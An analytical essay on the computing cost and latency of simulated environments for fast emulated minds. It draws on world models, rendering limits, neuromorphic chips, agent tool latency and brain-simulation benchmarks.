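Researchers have recently built systems that work almost entirely by filling in detail on demand. An interactive world model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of video, that generates video of a place as the user steers through it. The simplest versions store no map or objects and generate each view when the user turns to look.

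These systems have had the trouble with consistency that we would expect. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, calls generating long videos a long-standing bottleneck, because each new picture builds on earlier ones and the errors accumulate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *World-T3* that when the user turns round and goes back, the network makes up something new in the same place if the earlier pictures have dropped out of its recent context.

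The proposed remedy is a memory of fixed size that stores what the camera saw from each position. Cameras tend to move smoothly, so successive views are nearly the same, and the update rule is designed to add only what is new in each one. On a test of long trips that return to an earlier viewpoint, the squared error in the picture was about a third of the best rival system's. The remaining error is still equivalent to a typical pixel being wrong by about 12% of the full range of brightness, which a person returning to a familiar place would surely notice.

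Other groups have tried different kinds of memory. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores small patches of earlier pictures with their 3D positions and handles scenery separately from things that move, so a wall can stay the same while a person walks past it. *ReWorld* (2026) describes a system that can still reproduce its starting view after a 64-second round trip. It also explains that such memory is hard to combine with good steering, because steering works best when the network concentrates on the last few moments, whereas memory has no natural limit on how far back it must reach.

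The sessions are getting longer. Liu and Xue (2026), in *WorldPager*, generated 37.5 minutes of continuous video on a single consumer graphics card by moving old memories onto a solid-state drive and fetching them back shortly before they were needed for the camera's view. They found that the limit was storage space rather than the speed of moving the data. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) reports a single session that lasted more than an hour and passed through 20 scenarios.

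An hour is impressive for a neural network but short for someone who plans to live in the world it generates. For now, a fast mind would be better off in a conventional game world, where the program stores a list of objects and their positions, so a wall stays where it is. Learned models could then add detail.

### What these worlds cost to run

Consumer hardware can now handle conventional graphics. Liu and Xue's card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, is made for gaming and runs a detailed modern game smoothly. Its general-purpose circuits can do about 8 × 10^13 operations per second, and it has separate circuits for tracing light and running neural networks. So an adequate world, at least for sight and sound, needs roughly a sixth of the computing power estimated in 2008 for a convincing one.

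Learned worlds need more computing. Wu and colleagues' system produces 20.6 pictures per second, each 1,280 by 704 pixels, on one Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip. That chip can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision that neural networks commonly use. If the system uses the chip's full capacity at that precision, it needs four times as much computing as Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for a whole convincing environment, to produce a fairly small picture with no sound, touch or body. Qian and colleagues get similar performance, up to 20 pictures per second, from a single chip.

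Generating the picture would add only 0.2% to the computation for a mind that needs 10^18 operations per second, but it would take twice as much computation as a mind that needs 10^15. These are research systems and will probably become more efficient, but they don't support the idea that simulating a realistic world takes almost no computation.

According to Carlsmith, a processor that did about 10^14 operations per second cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. The convincing environment of 2008 would need five of these processors, costing $50,000, while a mind that needs 10^18 operations per second would take 10,000 of them, costing $100 million. Both figures leave out memory and communication, which Carlsmith warns can limit a real machine more than its arithmetic does.

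### Other people and animals

The estimates so far cover rooms, weather and furniture, but not companions. Three fully simulated companions, at 10^18 operations per second each, would require 6,000 times as much computation as a convincing environment.

Whether the computation needed to run companions counts as part of the environment depends on who the companions are. If four emulated people want to run anyway, each of them has three companions with no extra computation. Extra computation is needed only when the operators have to create people to keep somebody company, which also raises the question of what the operators owe those people.

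Bostrom considers saving computation by using what he calls shadow-people, who are simulated in just enough detail that the fully simulated people notice nothing suspicious. He admits that it isn't clear how much computation this would save, or whether anything could behave exactly like a real person without having experiences. The saving must depend on how well the fully simulated people get to know them. A simple script is enough to simulate a baker who sells somebody a loaf of bread every morning. But a husband of thirty years has to remember the holidays, argue about money and change his mind, and a program that can do all of this convincingly may need much of the computation that a mind needs.

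Even pets take a lot of computation if they are emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom put a cat's synapse count at 3% of a human's and a mouse's at 0.1%. If computation is proportional to the number of synapses, an emulated cat needs 3 × 10^16 operations per second, compared with 10^18 for its owner. The cat would need 60 times as much computation as the convincing simulated house they live in, and the mouse would need twice as much as the house. A video-game cat would need almost none, and would probably be good enough for many people.

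### Computers and laboratories

Bostrom treats computers as an exception to filling in detail on demand. A computer's visible results depend on billions of events that nobody watches, and its owner can often check the answers, so the simulation may have to represent it continuously, down to its individual logic elements. He didn't think this would be a problem for a civilisation far more advanced than ours, but he noted that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains.

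Operators can run a simulated laptop's programs directly on the real hardware and show the results on the simulated screen, which takes less computation than simulating the laptop's chips. The laptop then adds roughly the work its programs do. At 10^12 operations per subjective second, it adds a millionth to the computation for a fast mind that needs 10^18. A supercomputer can add much more. Carlsmith lists Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, at about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, so an emulated climate scientist who wanted that much computing per subjective second would need 40% more computation.

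The total cost rises with k, even though the proportion stays the same. At k = 1,000, giving the scientist one Fugaku's worth of computing per subjective second takes a thousand Fugakus outside the simulation, at about $1 billion each. If the scientist has only one, it will seem a thousand times slower than before the speedup, much as Cannell's workstation did.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard work out how this adds up across a whole population. They write C_Env for the average cost of a person's environment divided by the cost of the person's mind. Suppose a fraction f of the inhabitants own computers, each powerful enough to run R minds, and use them fully. Then

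C_Env ≥ f × R

If one inhabitant in ten owns a machine that could run 1,000 minds, C_Env is at least 100, and less than 1% of all the computing goes to running the inhabitants themselves. Unless the operators supply more hardware, the whole simulation will slow down. The inhabitants won't notice, but k, measured from outside, will drop by a factor of about 100. The operators could prevent this by rationing computer time inside the simulation or charging for it.

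Laboratories, the one exception that Andrew G. made, can be even harder to simulate because of quantum physics. Even in the simplest case, where each particle has two states, the straightforward description of a system doubles in size with each particle added, so 50 particles need about 10^15 numbers and 100 particles need about 10^30. There are shortcuts for many systems, but not for all.

The usual example is the fractional quantum Hall effect, which appears when electrons confined to a thin layer are made very cold and put in a strong magnetic field. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Ringel and Kovrizhin as showing that simulating such a phenomenon would be exponentially difficult. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard describe the result more narrowly, as ruling out one important family of methods called quantum Monte Carlo. They also assume that a quantum computer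 could simulate our physics efficiently, so operators who had one might be able to simulate a laboratory where the effect appears.

Most people never visit a quantum physics laboratory, and a student who repeats a famous experiment can be given the recorded result. Only new experiments would require simulating the physics, and the operators could always have those done in a real laboratory, which would run at its usual pace.

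### How good the world has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom think that simulating a convincing world takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that a mind needs. But in *The Age of Em*, Hanson thinks that simulating many familiar places so well that an emulation could not tell them from the real thing, even on careful examination, might take many times as much computing power as the emulation's brain.

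The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two sides consider different cases. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to fool the senses of somebody living in a room. Hanson describes somebody who tries to catch the simulation making a mistake, and who may scratch the paint, burn the curtains or look at a drop of pond water under a lens. Simulating all of that would take more than a few hundred TFLOPS.

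Hanson doesn't think fast minds would need such a world. People today are comfortable and reasonably productive in video games, which use vastly less computing than an emulation would. He expects environments that need little computing to be good enough for nearly everything emulations do, at work or at leisure. A more realistic office might make people work better, so how much more to spend on realism is an economic decision.

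Suppose that an emulated worker's output is worth about what the worker's computing costs. If the mind needs 10^18 operations per second, a convincing environment adds about 0.05% to the computing bill, so it pays for itself if it raises output by the same percentage. Almost any employer would buy it. If the mind needs only 10^15, the environment would have to raise output by about half, and most employers would probably settle for something more like a video game.

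There are several ways to get more realism for the money. One is for many people to share a world. If the shared part costs W and each person's own body and view cost V, the cost per person is

V + W ÷ n

where n is the number of people. Imagine an unusually detailed town that takes 10^17 operations per second, with 5 × 10^14 on top for each person's body and view. For a single inhabitant whose mind needs 10^18, the environment adds about 10%. With a thousand inhabitants it adds only 0.06% each. Sharing doesn't reduce V, since everybody looks at the town from a different place, and everyone who shares it has to run at the same speed.

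Another way to save computation is to use coarser physics where people will accept it. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which people accepted a 20% change in an object's length when they weren't paying direct attention to it, and a 3% change when they were. They argue that a simulation only has to be plausible, and that plausible physics can look more realistic than accurate physics.

Hanson also suggests bypassing the simulated eye. Normally the program would calculate the light reaching each point on the simulated retina, and the emulation would then have to turn those points into lines and areas. The program could instead send the lines and areas straight to the neurons that would have received them. This would save the program from calculating the light and the emulation from simulating the retina's response to it.

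It requires knowing what signals those neurons normally receive. We understand the retina fairly well, but we know much less about how activity deeper in the brain represents a scene, and a wrong signal might produce a hallucination or no image at all. Early emulations would therefore probably have to start with ordinary pictures shown to simulated eyes.

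## Whether the environment can be computed fast enough

A simulated world can need far less computation than the mind living in it and still be too slow to live in. The total computation determines how many processors the operators have to buy, but the inhabitant also needs each response to arrive on time. When they turn their head, the new view has to appear within a few hundredths of a simulated second, which at a speedup of k = 1,000 is a few hundredths of a millisecond in real time.

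Engineers distinguish a computer's throughput, which is how much computation it does per second, from its latency, which is how long one particular result takes. A film studio can manage with high throughput alone. According to American Scientist, Pixar made *Ratatouille* (2007) on about 850 computers with nearly 3,200 processors, and the average frame took about 23,000 seconds to render. If each processor worked on a separate frame, the studio could finish about 12,000 frames a day, or eight minutes of film. But someone exploring the film's kitchen interactively would wait more than six hours for each new view. Doubling the number of processors would double the daily output, but the wait would stay the same unless programmers could divide the work within a frame.

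### The dark room

In Cannell's 2011 thought experiment, designers raise artificial minds in a virtual world at ordinary speed. One of them then learns to run a million times faster. At 60 pictures per subjective second, it would need 60 million pictures per outside second, and no graphics chip can draw that many, so Cannell leaves it in a "dark and empty" room with a text terminal. The terminal would be slow too, because a gigahertz computer, which runs a billion clock cycles a second, would complete only a thousand cycles per subjective second. Compiling even a simple program would take a subjective year.

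One commenter replied that anybody who could build massively parallel chips for the mind could also build them for graphics. Graphics suits such chips very well, because a program can compute the colour of most pixels without knowing the others.

Cannell, who worked on video game graphics, answered that even an absurd number of chips wouldn't be enough. Once every pixel has its own arithmetic unit, the work can't be divided further, and each unit must still carry out its steps in order. If the artificial brain and the graphics chips both ran at about a gigahertz, the chips would have a few dozen cycles to draw each picture, while Cannell thought the fastest rendering software of the time needed about a million.

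A million cycles at a gigahertz takes one millisecond, which allows 1,000 frames a second. By Cannell's estimate, then, ordinary graphics could already have kept up with a mind at about k = 17. They would fall behind at some speed between that and k = 1,000,000.

### The longest chain of steps

The commenter and Cannell were talking about different limits. Suppose that one update of the world takes W operations in total, and that P processors each do one operation per clock cycle. Then the update takes at least W/P cycles. But some operations need the results of others. The longest chain in which each operation must wait for the one before is called the critical path, and if it contains C operations, the update takes at least C cycles however many processors there are. So the time per update, T, obeys

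T ≥ the larger of W/P and C

Good scheduling can get fairly close to this. In any cycle, either all the processors are busy, or some are idle because every operation that is ready is already running. The first case can happen in at most W/P cycles. The second shortens the longest remaining chain by one step, so it can happen in at most C cycles. The update therefore takes at most W/P + C cycles.

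If each update covers a simulated interval h, the speedup is k = h ÷ T. Measuring C in seconds rather than cycles, we get

k ≤ h ÷ C

The number of processors has dropped out.

If a picture has two million pixels and each needs 5,000 operations, the total is 10^10 operations. At 3 gigahertz, a thousand processors need at least 10 million cycles, or 3.3 milliseconds, so they can supply 60 pictures per simulated second at up to k = 5. A million processors raise the limit to 5,000, and ten million raise it to 50,000. If the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence is 1,000 long, adding more processors won't raise the limit any further. The commenter was therefore right that parallel hardware could speed up graphics a great deal, though Cannell was also right that it couldn't reach an arbitrary k.

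The table shows how many clock cycles a 3-gigahertz processor has for each update. For the brain model, it uses the time step of a tenth of a millisecond that Sandberg and Bostrom suggest.

| Update | Simulated time it covers | Cycles at k = 1 | Cycles at k = 1,000 | Cycles at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture, 60 per second | 16.7 ms | 50 million | 50,000 | 50 |
| Forces on the skin, 1,000 per second | 1 ms | 3 million | 3,000 | 3 |
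| One step of the brain model | 0.1 ms | 300,000 | 300 | 0.3 |

Cannell pointed out that fifty cycles is very few for a picture. At the same speed, the brain model has only a third of a cycle per step, and a processor can't do anything in that time. Even if one cycle were enough for a step, a brain model on this hardware could not run faster than k = 300,000. If each step needs a chain of 30 operations, which is still very short, the limit is k = 10,000. At that speed, the program has 5,000 cycles for each picture and 300 for each update of the skin.

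Computing a picture becomes the bottleneck only when its chain of operations is more than about 167 times as long as the chain for a brain step. For touch, the threshold is 10 times. So if the mind and the world run on the same kind of digital hardware, the mind can easily reach its speed limit first.

With today's graphics software, rendering might limit the speed before the brain model does. If drawing a picture takes a million cycles in sequence, as Cannell estimated, rendering limits k to 50 at 3 gigahertz. A brain model at k = 50 has 6,000 cycles per step, and it may well be possible to compute a step in fewer. But programmers have never had much reason to draw pictures faster than people can see them. *LLMs can be faster*, an essay on Gwern's website, gives the example of virtual reality headsets, which respond to the wearer's movements by rendering a new view every 10 milliseconds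 on cheap, battery-powered hardware. Those headsets only need to be fast enough for a human, so they are little guide to how fast a renderer designed for a mind at k = 1,000 could be.

### Updates that can overlap

The limit is strictest when each update depends on the one before. This is true of the brain model and of the positions of objects in the simulated world. For example, the program can't compute a ball's bounce until it has worked out that the ball has reached the floor.

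The time limit is looser for pictures. A renderer can start on the next picture before finishing the last, as long as the program has already computed where everything is. The pictures then arrive at the full rate, but each is slightly out of date. On ordinary computers, a pointer that lags about 50 milliseconds behind the mouse still feels responsive. If an emulation could tolerate the same lag in simulated time, the renderer would have 150 cycles to finish each picture at k = 1,000,000 and 150,000 at k = 1,000, three times as many as in the table.

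A touch signal from the hand takes over ten milliseconds to travel a metre along even a fast nerve fibre, so the program can deliver the signal that much later than the contact without the brain noticing any difference. This delay doesn't help the program calculate the contact itself, because the force at each moment depends on how far the skin had already been pushed in.

Sound leaves little computing time per sample, because good recordings contain 44,100 samples per second. At k = 1,000, each sample gets 68 cycles, fewer than the brain model has for each step. A program that simulated the air in a room one sample at a time would slow the mind down. But if the program has a model of what is making the noise and how the room echoes, it can calculate several milliseconds of sound at once, with different processors working on different samples. The number of samples then affects W much more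 than C.

### Two kinds of hardware

A digital brain model would stall long before k = 1,000,000. Cannell got a mind to that speed by assuming an artificial cortex built from about 10^14 memristors, rather than a program running on an ordinary processor. Memristors are electronic parts that Cannell expected to do the work of synapses by storing the strength of a connection and applying it in the same place. A physical neuron made from them responds directly to its inputs instead of working through a list of instructions, and Cannell assumed it could do so about a billion times a second.

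The simulated room is dark because Cannell gave the mind special hardware and the world ordinary graphics chips. Another commenter found this odd, and asked whether seeing was really orders of magnitude easier than drawing on hardware like the mind's. There is no obvious reason it would be. Our brains produce images when we dream at roughly the pace at which we see, so circuits like those in the artificial cortex should be able to produce images as fast as the cortex runs. When a third reader suggested stimulating the mind's visual imagination directly, Cannell agreed, and thought neuromorphic designs might eventually let a mind enter lucid dreams while fully conscious.

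Cannell's point about the slow workstation holds up better. Drawing and dreaming are always the same kind of task, so engineers can build circuits for them, but a workstation has to run whatever program its user writes. Many programs contain long chains of steps that nobody knows how to shorten. A fast mind could write programs that split their work among many processors, as one reader proposed, but it would still find a 3-gigahertz processor painfully slow for anything else.

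### Chips that run a brain and a world together

Some small systems already speed up a neural network and its environment together. Researchers at Heidelberg University built BrainScaleS-2, a neuromorphic system whose analog neurons run about 1,000 times faster than living ones. An ordinary digital processor on the same chip handles learning, and the researchers have also used it to simulate an environment.

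In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018) taught a prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses to play a simplified version of Pong. A ball bounces off three walls, and the player must keep a paddle under it on the open fourth side. The processor divided the playing field into 32 columns, with one neuron for each. Each turn, it sent the neurons a burst of spikes through the synapses assigned to the ball's column and moved the paddle towards the column of whichever neuron fired most. It then calculated a reward from how close the aim was, adjusted the synapses and moved the ball.

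Each turn took 0.4 milliseconds and contained 200 biological milliseconds of network activity, which makes k about 500 for the complete loop. The network took 0.22 milliseconds of each turn. The processor used the other 0.18, nearly all of it for learning and a negligible amount for simulating the game. After 50,000 turns, or 25 seconds, the network could aim well enough to catch the ball from 93% of the columns. That much activity would have taken a living network nearly three hours. A software version on a desktop processor took 40 minutes, although Wunderlich and colleagues had not optimised its learning code for speed.

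A simulated bee needs a slightly richer environment. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2024) used 18 of the chip's neurons to model the circuit bees use to find their way home. The processor kept track of the bee's position, heading and speed on an empty plane. For the first 50 milliseconds (50 seconds of biological time), it made the bee wander at random while the neurons received signals about its direction and speed. Then the neurons took over steering. After some tuning of the synapses, the bee's average error in finding home was 1% of the typical distance it had flown.

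The processor updated the bee's world every 100 microseconds, or ten times per biological second. Since the processor runs at 100 megahertz, it had 10,000 cycles for each update. But it also had to be ready to send a spike every 10 microseconds, and a full update took longer than that. Schreiber and colleagues therefore split the update into three parts and sent spikes between the parts.

The tuning involved 4,800 flights, in 320 generations of 15 bees each. The flights would have taken more than 11 days if run one after another at biological speed. Fifteen real-time machines working in parallel would have taken 17.8 hours, and more machines would not have helped, because each generation depended on the results of the one before. A single accelerated chip finished in 32 minutes, again averaging about 500 times biological speed. The flying took only 16 of those minutes, and the rest presumably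 went on setting up the flights and reading out the data.

Schreiber and colleagues write that if a fast network has to interact with a body or an environment, that body or environment must run faster too, because otherwise the parts would act on different timescales and the result would not be biologically plausible. Shulman makes the same point in reply to Myers, but Schreiber and colleagues treat it as a practical requirement for getting an experiment to work.

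A slow environment is also a bigger problem for analog chips. A digital brain model can pause until a late update arrives, so the delay has no effect inside the simulation. The physical neurons on an analog chip are harder to slow down or halt, as *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) points out. In the Pong experiment, the neurons presumably kept running while the processor was busy, so every turn would have included a gap of about 180 biological milliseconds. The gap doesn't matter in a game where the ball moves only between turns, but a person would probably notice if the world froze several times a second.

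The same group also connected a chip to a real machine whose two motors move a light sensor across a screen. They had to make the moving parts as light and simple as possible so that the machine could respond quickly enough for neurons running at k = 1,000. Making a human-sized robot body respond quickly enough for a fast mind would be much harder.

These experiments used a few dozen neurons and worlds that were primitive even by 1980 standards, so they don't show that anyone could run a person and a city at k = 1,000. Adding more analog neurons doesn't slow them down, but a more complicated world takes the processor longer to compute. Wunderlich and colleagues expected this to limit what they could simulate on the chip, and suggested splitting the world among several processors or moving it to a separate computer. A separate computer adds latency. If a message takes 10 microseconds each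 way, every exchange takes 20 simulated milliseconds at k = 1,000, which is longer than the gap between two pictures.

But the chip's processor was slow by current standards. A 3-gigahertz processor would have 300,000 cycles for each update of the bee's world instead of 10,000.

### Thousands of worlds, or one fast one

Robotics researchers train control programs in simulated worlds, and the speeds they quote can be mistaken for very large values of k. The announcement of version 3 of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, advertises millions of simulation steps per second on specialised chips. That figure is the total throughput of a version designed to simulate thousands or tens of thousands of separate scenes side by side. According to an older edition of the MuJoCo manual, this version can run a single scene ten times slower than the standard version does on an ordinary processor.

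Suppose a chip does two million steps per second, spread evenly over 10,000 scenes, and each step covers 2 milliseconds of simulated time. Together the scenes simulate 4,000 seconds every second. But each scene gets only 200 of those steps, which cover 0.4 simulated seconds, so anyone living in it would be at k = 0.4, slower than real time. If an ordinary processor could do one step of the same scene in 20 microseconds, it would run that scene at k = 100, while producing a fortieth of the chip's total simulated time.

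Training needs high throughput. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes robot tasks that once took days of training on several computers and now take minutes or hours on a single graphics chip. The robot's control program learns from thousands of short trials in parallel, as if thousands of copies of a person could pool their memories at the end of each day without any copy having to live fast. These simulators are therefore better evidence that we could house many minds at ordinary speed than that we could house one mind at high speed.

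*MuJoCo Playground* keeps the control program and its world on the same chip, as the Heidelberg group did, so that they don't have to pass data between devices at every step. This would help a fast mind too. Programmers can also record the whole sequence of commands for a graphics chip once and replay it, so the chip doesn't have to wait for another processor to issue each one. Both measures shorten the time each step takes without reducing the amount of computation.

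Learned world models, which generate video as the user steers, are harder to run at high k. Wu and colleagues and Qian and colleagues built systems that produce about 20 pictures a second on a data-centre chip, enough for somewhat jerky vision at k = 1. Equally smooth vision at k = 1,000 would require 20,000 pictures a second, or one every 50 microseconds. A second chip can't simply generate every other picture, because each picture depends on the ones before it.

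The work of generating a single picture must also be done in order, because each layer of a neural network needs the output of the one before. If a picture takes 160 layers' worth of work in sequence, each layer has about 0.3 microseconds, or just over 900 cycles at 3 gigahertz. That may be possible on hardware designed for it, but current systems are very far from it. A conventional game world is better for speed as well as for consistency.

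### AI agents already wait for their tools

People have now measured what happens when a fast thinker depends on slower software. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in turns. It asks for a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, waits for the result, and then decides what to do next. *TomasuLLM* (2026) approximates the time for a whole task as

task time = the sum, over all turns, of (model time + slowest tool call in that turn)

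This is a critical path like the ones above. Running several tools at once helps only if the model can specify each call before seeing the previous call's result. *SPORK* (2026) reports that only 15% to 25% of tool calls on two sets of test tasks could run in parallel with the previous call.

Estimates of how much time is spent waiting for tools vary a lot. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounts for 71% to 98% of the running time, which leaves at most 29% for the tools. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) puts the tools' share at 13% to 48%. Chang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), and in five of them the tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model.

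Everyday use may involve more waiting than test tasks do. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their own work. Tools took 59.8% of the time between a request and its answer. Most calls were quick, with a median of 0.3 seconds, but the 4% that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. These developers were building and testing computer systems, which probably involves more long-running commands than most people's work. (The agents spent far longer waiting for their users. Even when Zhu and colleagues counted no gap as longer than an hour, waiting for the human took up 64% of the average session.)

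A mind at k = 1,000 would experience even the median call as a wait of five minutes.

Waiting for tools becomes a bigger problem as models get faster (*AOSpec*, 2026). In Zhu and colleagues' data, the model wrote a median of 214 tokens (word fragments) per turn. At 65 tokens a second, that takes 3.3 seconds, about eleven times as long as the median tool call. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes 0.2 seconds, less than the median tool call.

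OpenAI ran into this when it prepared to release a model that writes at about that speed. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that earlier flagship models wrote about 65 tokens a second, slowly enough to hide delays in the surrounding software. That software checked each request and reprocessed the whole conversation every time the agent came back with a tool's result. With the new model, users would have spent too much time waiting for the software, so the engineers changed it to keep a connection open and process only what was new. This made complete agent runs up to 40% faster.

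More processors help with some tools but not others. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) raised the number of processor cores available to the tools from two to eight, with a new request arriving every two seconds on average. The table shows how many times faster the agents finished.

| Task | What mostly holds the agent up | Gain from two to eight cores |
|---|---|---|
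| Answering questions from a local library of text | Searching the library | 13 times faster |
| Fixing software | A mixture of the model and local commands | 1.88 times faster |
| Searching the web | Replies from the model and from websites | 1.04 times faster |

Library search is limited by throughput, because too few cores have to do too much work. The gain can exceed four times because requests had been piling up in a queue. Local processors can't reduce the latency of web search, which depends on how soon somebody else's website replies.

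For the software tasks, the benefit of extra cores depended on the model's speed. When Choi and colleagues made the model's replies take three times as long, the extra cores made the agents only 1.09 times faster. The slower model's tool calls were more spread out, so two cores could nearly keep up. A faster mind needs more computing power for its environment even if its world stays the same, as we would expect if the mind and the environment both need computing power in proportion to k.

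When extra processors can't shorten a tool call, predicting the call and running it early can sometimes save time. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a large model with a smaller, faster one. While the large model is still choosing its next action, the small one predicts a sequence of actions and carries them out on a separate copy of the environment. If the large model's next action matches the first prediction, the system accepts the whole sequence along with its results. This cut total time by 18.6% on one set of tasks and by 44.9% on another, where the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

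A simulated world could do something similar for a fast mind. While the inhabitant decides whether to look left, right or straight ahead, the computer could prepare all three views and discard two. The number of versions grows quickly, since preparing for every sequence of four such choices takes 3^4 = 81 versions of the world. But if simulating the world takes only 0.05% as much computation as simulating the mind, 81 versions would take only about 4% as much.

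## How fast hardware can run a mind

When Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed brain simulations in 2008, most ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than the tissue they modelled. Researchers can now simulate a small piece of cortex more than 20 times faster than real time, but a model with as many neurons as a human brain has taken over a minute to simulate one second. None of these programs emulates a person, but they have to store synapses and deliver spikes, as an emulation would, so they are the best evidence we have about what values of k real machines could reach.

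### Measured speeds

Researchers usually report a real-time factor, which is computing time divided by simulated time. The speedup factor, k, is its inverse, so a real-time factor of 0.5 means k = 2.

The standard test is a circuit of about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, modelled on the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how simulating it became a contest. In 2014, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of the circuit's activity. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reported the first real-time simulation, on the purpose-built machine SpiNNaker. By 2023, a cluster of 35 programmable chips had reached k = 20. The record is now k = 22.7, reported in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*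 (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), using four chips that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Progress on this circuit was very fast for five years and has since slowed.

Larger models run much more slowly. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated patches from 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex about 15 times slower than real time. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), a model of a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer has almost ten million neurons. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. One of its builders told GeekWire that it ran 32 times slower than real time, which he called impressive because simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower.

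At human scale, *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) simulated 86 billion neurons and needed 65 to 119 seconds for each second of activity. Its time step was one millisecond, ten times longer than the test circuit's, so a finer version would presumably have been slower. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has since simulated as many neurons with 100 trillion synapses, twice as many as before, on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. *CerebroSim* reports how efficiently the program used the machine, but not a real-time factor.

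*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated the complete nervous system of a male fruit fly slightly faster than real time on one inexpensive programmable chip.

| What the program simulates | Year | Neurons | Synapses or connections | Hardware | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale brain | 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| Mouse cortex, with detailed neurons | 2025 | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | 0.03 |
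| Visual areas of macaque cortex | 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics chips | 0.07 |
| Fruit fly nervous system | 2026 | 166,700 | 25.6 million | 1 programmable chip | 1.15 |
| Test circuit of cortex | 2026 | 77,169 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 |

A simulation's speed also depends on what the brain is doing, because more spikes require more computation. Lu and colleagues' simulation time rose from 65 seconds to 119 when the average neuron fired 30 times a second instead of 7. Ye's fly simulation kept up with real time when shown handwritten digits, but fell behind when shown a plain white field. A simulated fly brain on twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips has run anywhere from 18 times faster than real time to almost 6 times slower. An emulation's k would probably vary in the same way from moment to moment.

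### Why small networks beat real time

At every time step in these programs, the processors update their neurons, collect the new spikes, send them to the processors that hold the receiving neurons, and add each spike's effect there. In the test circuit, about 25 neurons fire in each 0.1-millisecond step. Each has 3,880 outgoing synapses on average, so the machine must make about 96,000 deliveries per step. Schöfmann and colleagues' four chips run 35,328 instruction streams at once, so each stream handles an average of 2.7 deliveries.

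At k = 22.7, a step lasts 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,000 clock cycles. Adding two or three numbers takes very few of those. The rest are used to work out where each spike has to go, move data, and wait, since no stream can start the next step until the busiest one has finished. Updating the neurons, the part that looks most like simulating a brain, takes the least time.

Adding chips can therefore slow the circuit down. When Schöfmann and colleagues spread it over eight chips, each had half as much to do, but k dropped from 22.7 to 15.6. Keeping the circuit's data close together helps more than adding processors. Engineers can't keep a bigger brain on a few chips because its synapses won't fit, so its spikes have to travel further and reach more places.

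Size isn't the whole explanation, however. Lu and colleagues list a 2019 simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. It had a billion neurons and still ran faster than real time. The simulation used coarse time steps of one millisecond, and the cerebellum is also unusually easy to divide up, because its wiring repeats in a regular pattern and its neurons average only about 85 synapses each. The cortex has dozens of times more synapses per neuron, and many of them connect distant regions.

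### Moving weights and spikes

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top graphics chip can do that much arithmetic but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the simulation needs four to seven chips just to fit in memory.

Reading the memory fast enough is harder than having enough of it. To deliver each spike, a program must look up the synapse's strength, delay and target, which take up 7 bytes in Schöfmann and colleagues' program. At 7 spikes a second per neuron, Lu and colleagues' model makes about 3.3 × 10^14 deliveries per simulated second, which would require reading 2.3 × 10^15 bytes. Their graphics chips could together read 1.4 × 10^16 bytes per second, enough in theory to run the model at six times real time (k = 6). The measured speed was about 400 times lower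 than that.

Part of the reason is that memory chips reach their advertised rate only when they read long runs of neighbouring data. Spikes are rare and come from all over the network, so the program keeps jumping to new places in memory. Feng and colleagues' simulation did 2.4 × 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, only about 1% of its processors' peak rate.

Engineers can avoid most of the delay by putting memory beside each processor, as Graphcore's chips do. Reading any location there takes six clock cycles, whatever was read before it. But each chip has less than a gigabyte of this memory, and the test circuit only just fits on four chips. At the same density, 100 trillion synapses would need 1.3 million chips. Ye had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The simulation has to read and rewrite the state of every fly neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, which would have required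 almost seven times the capacity of the chip's link to outside memory. Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24 so that all the states fitted on the chip.

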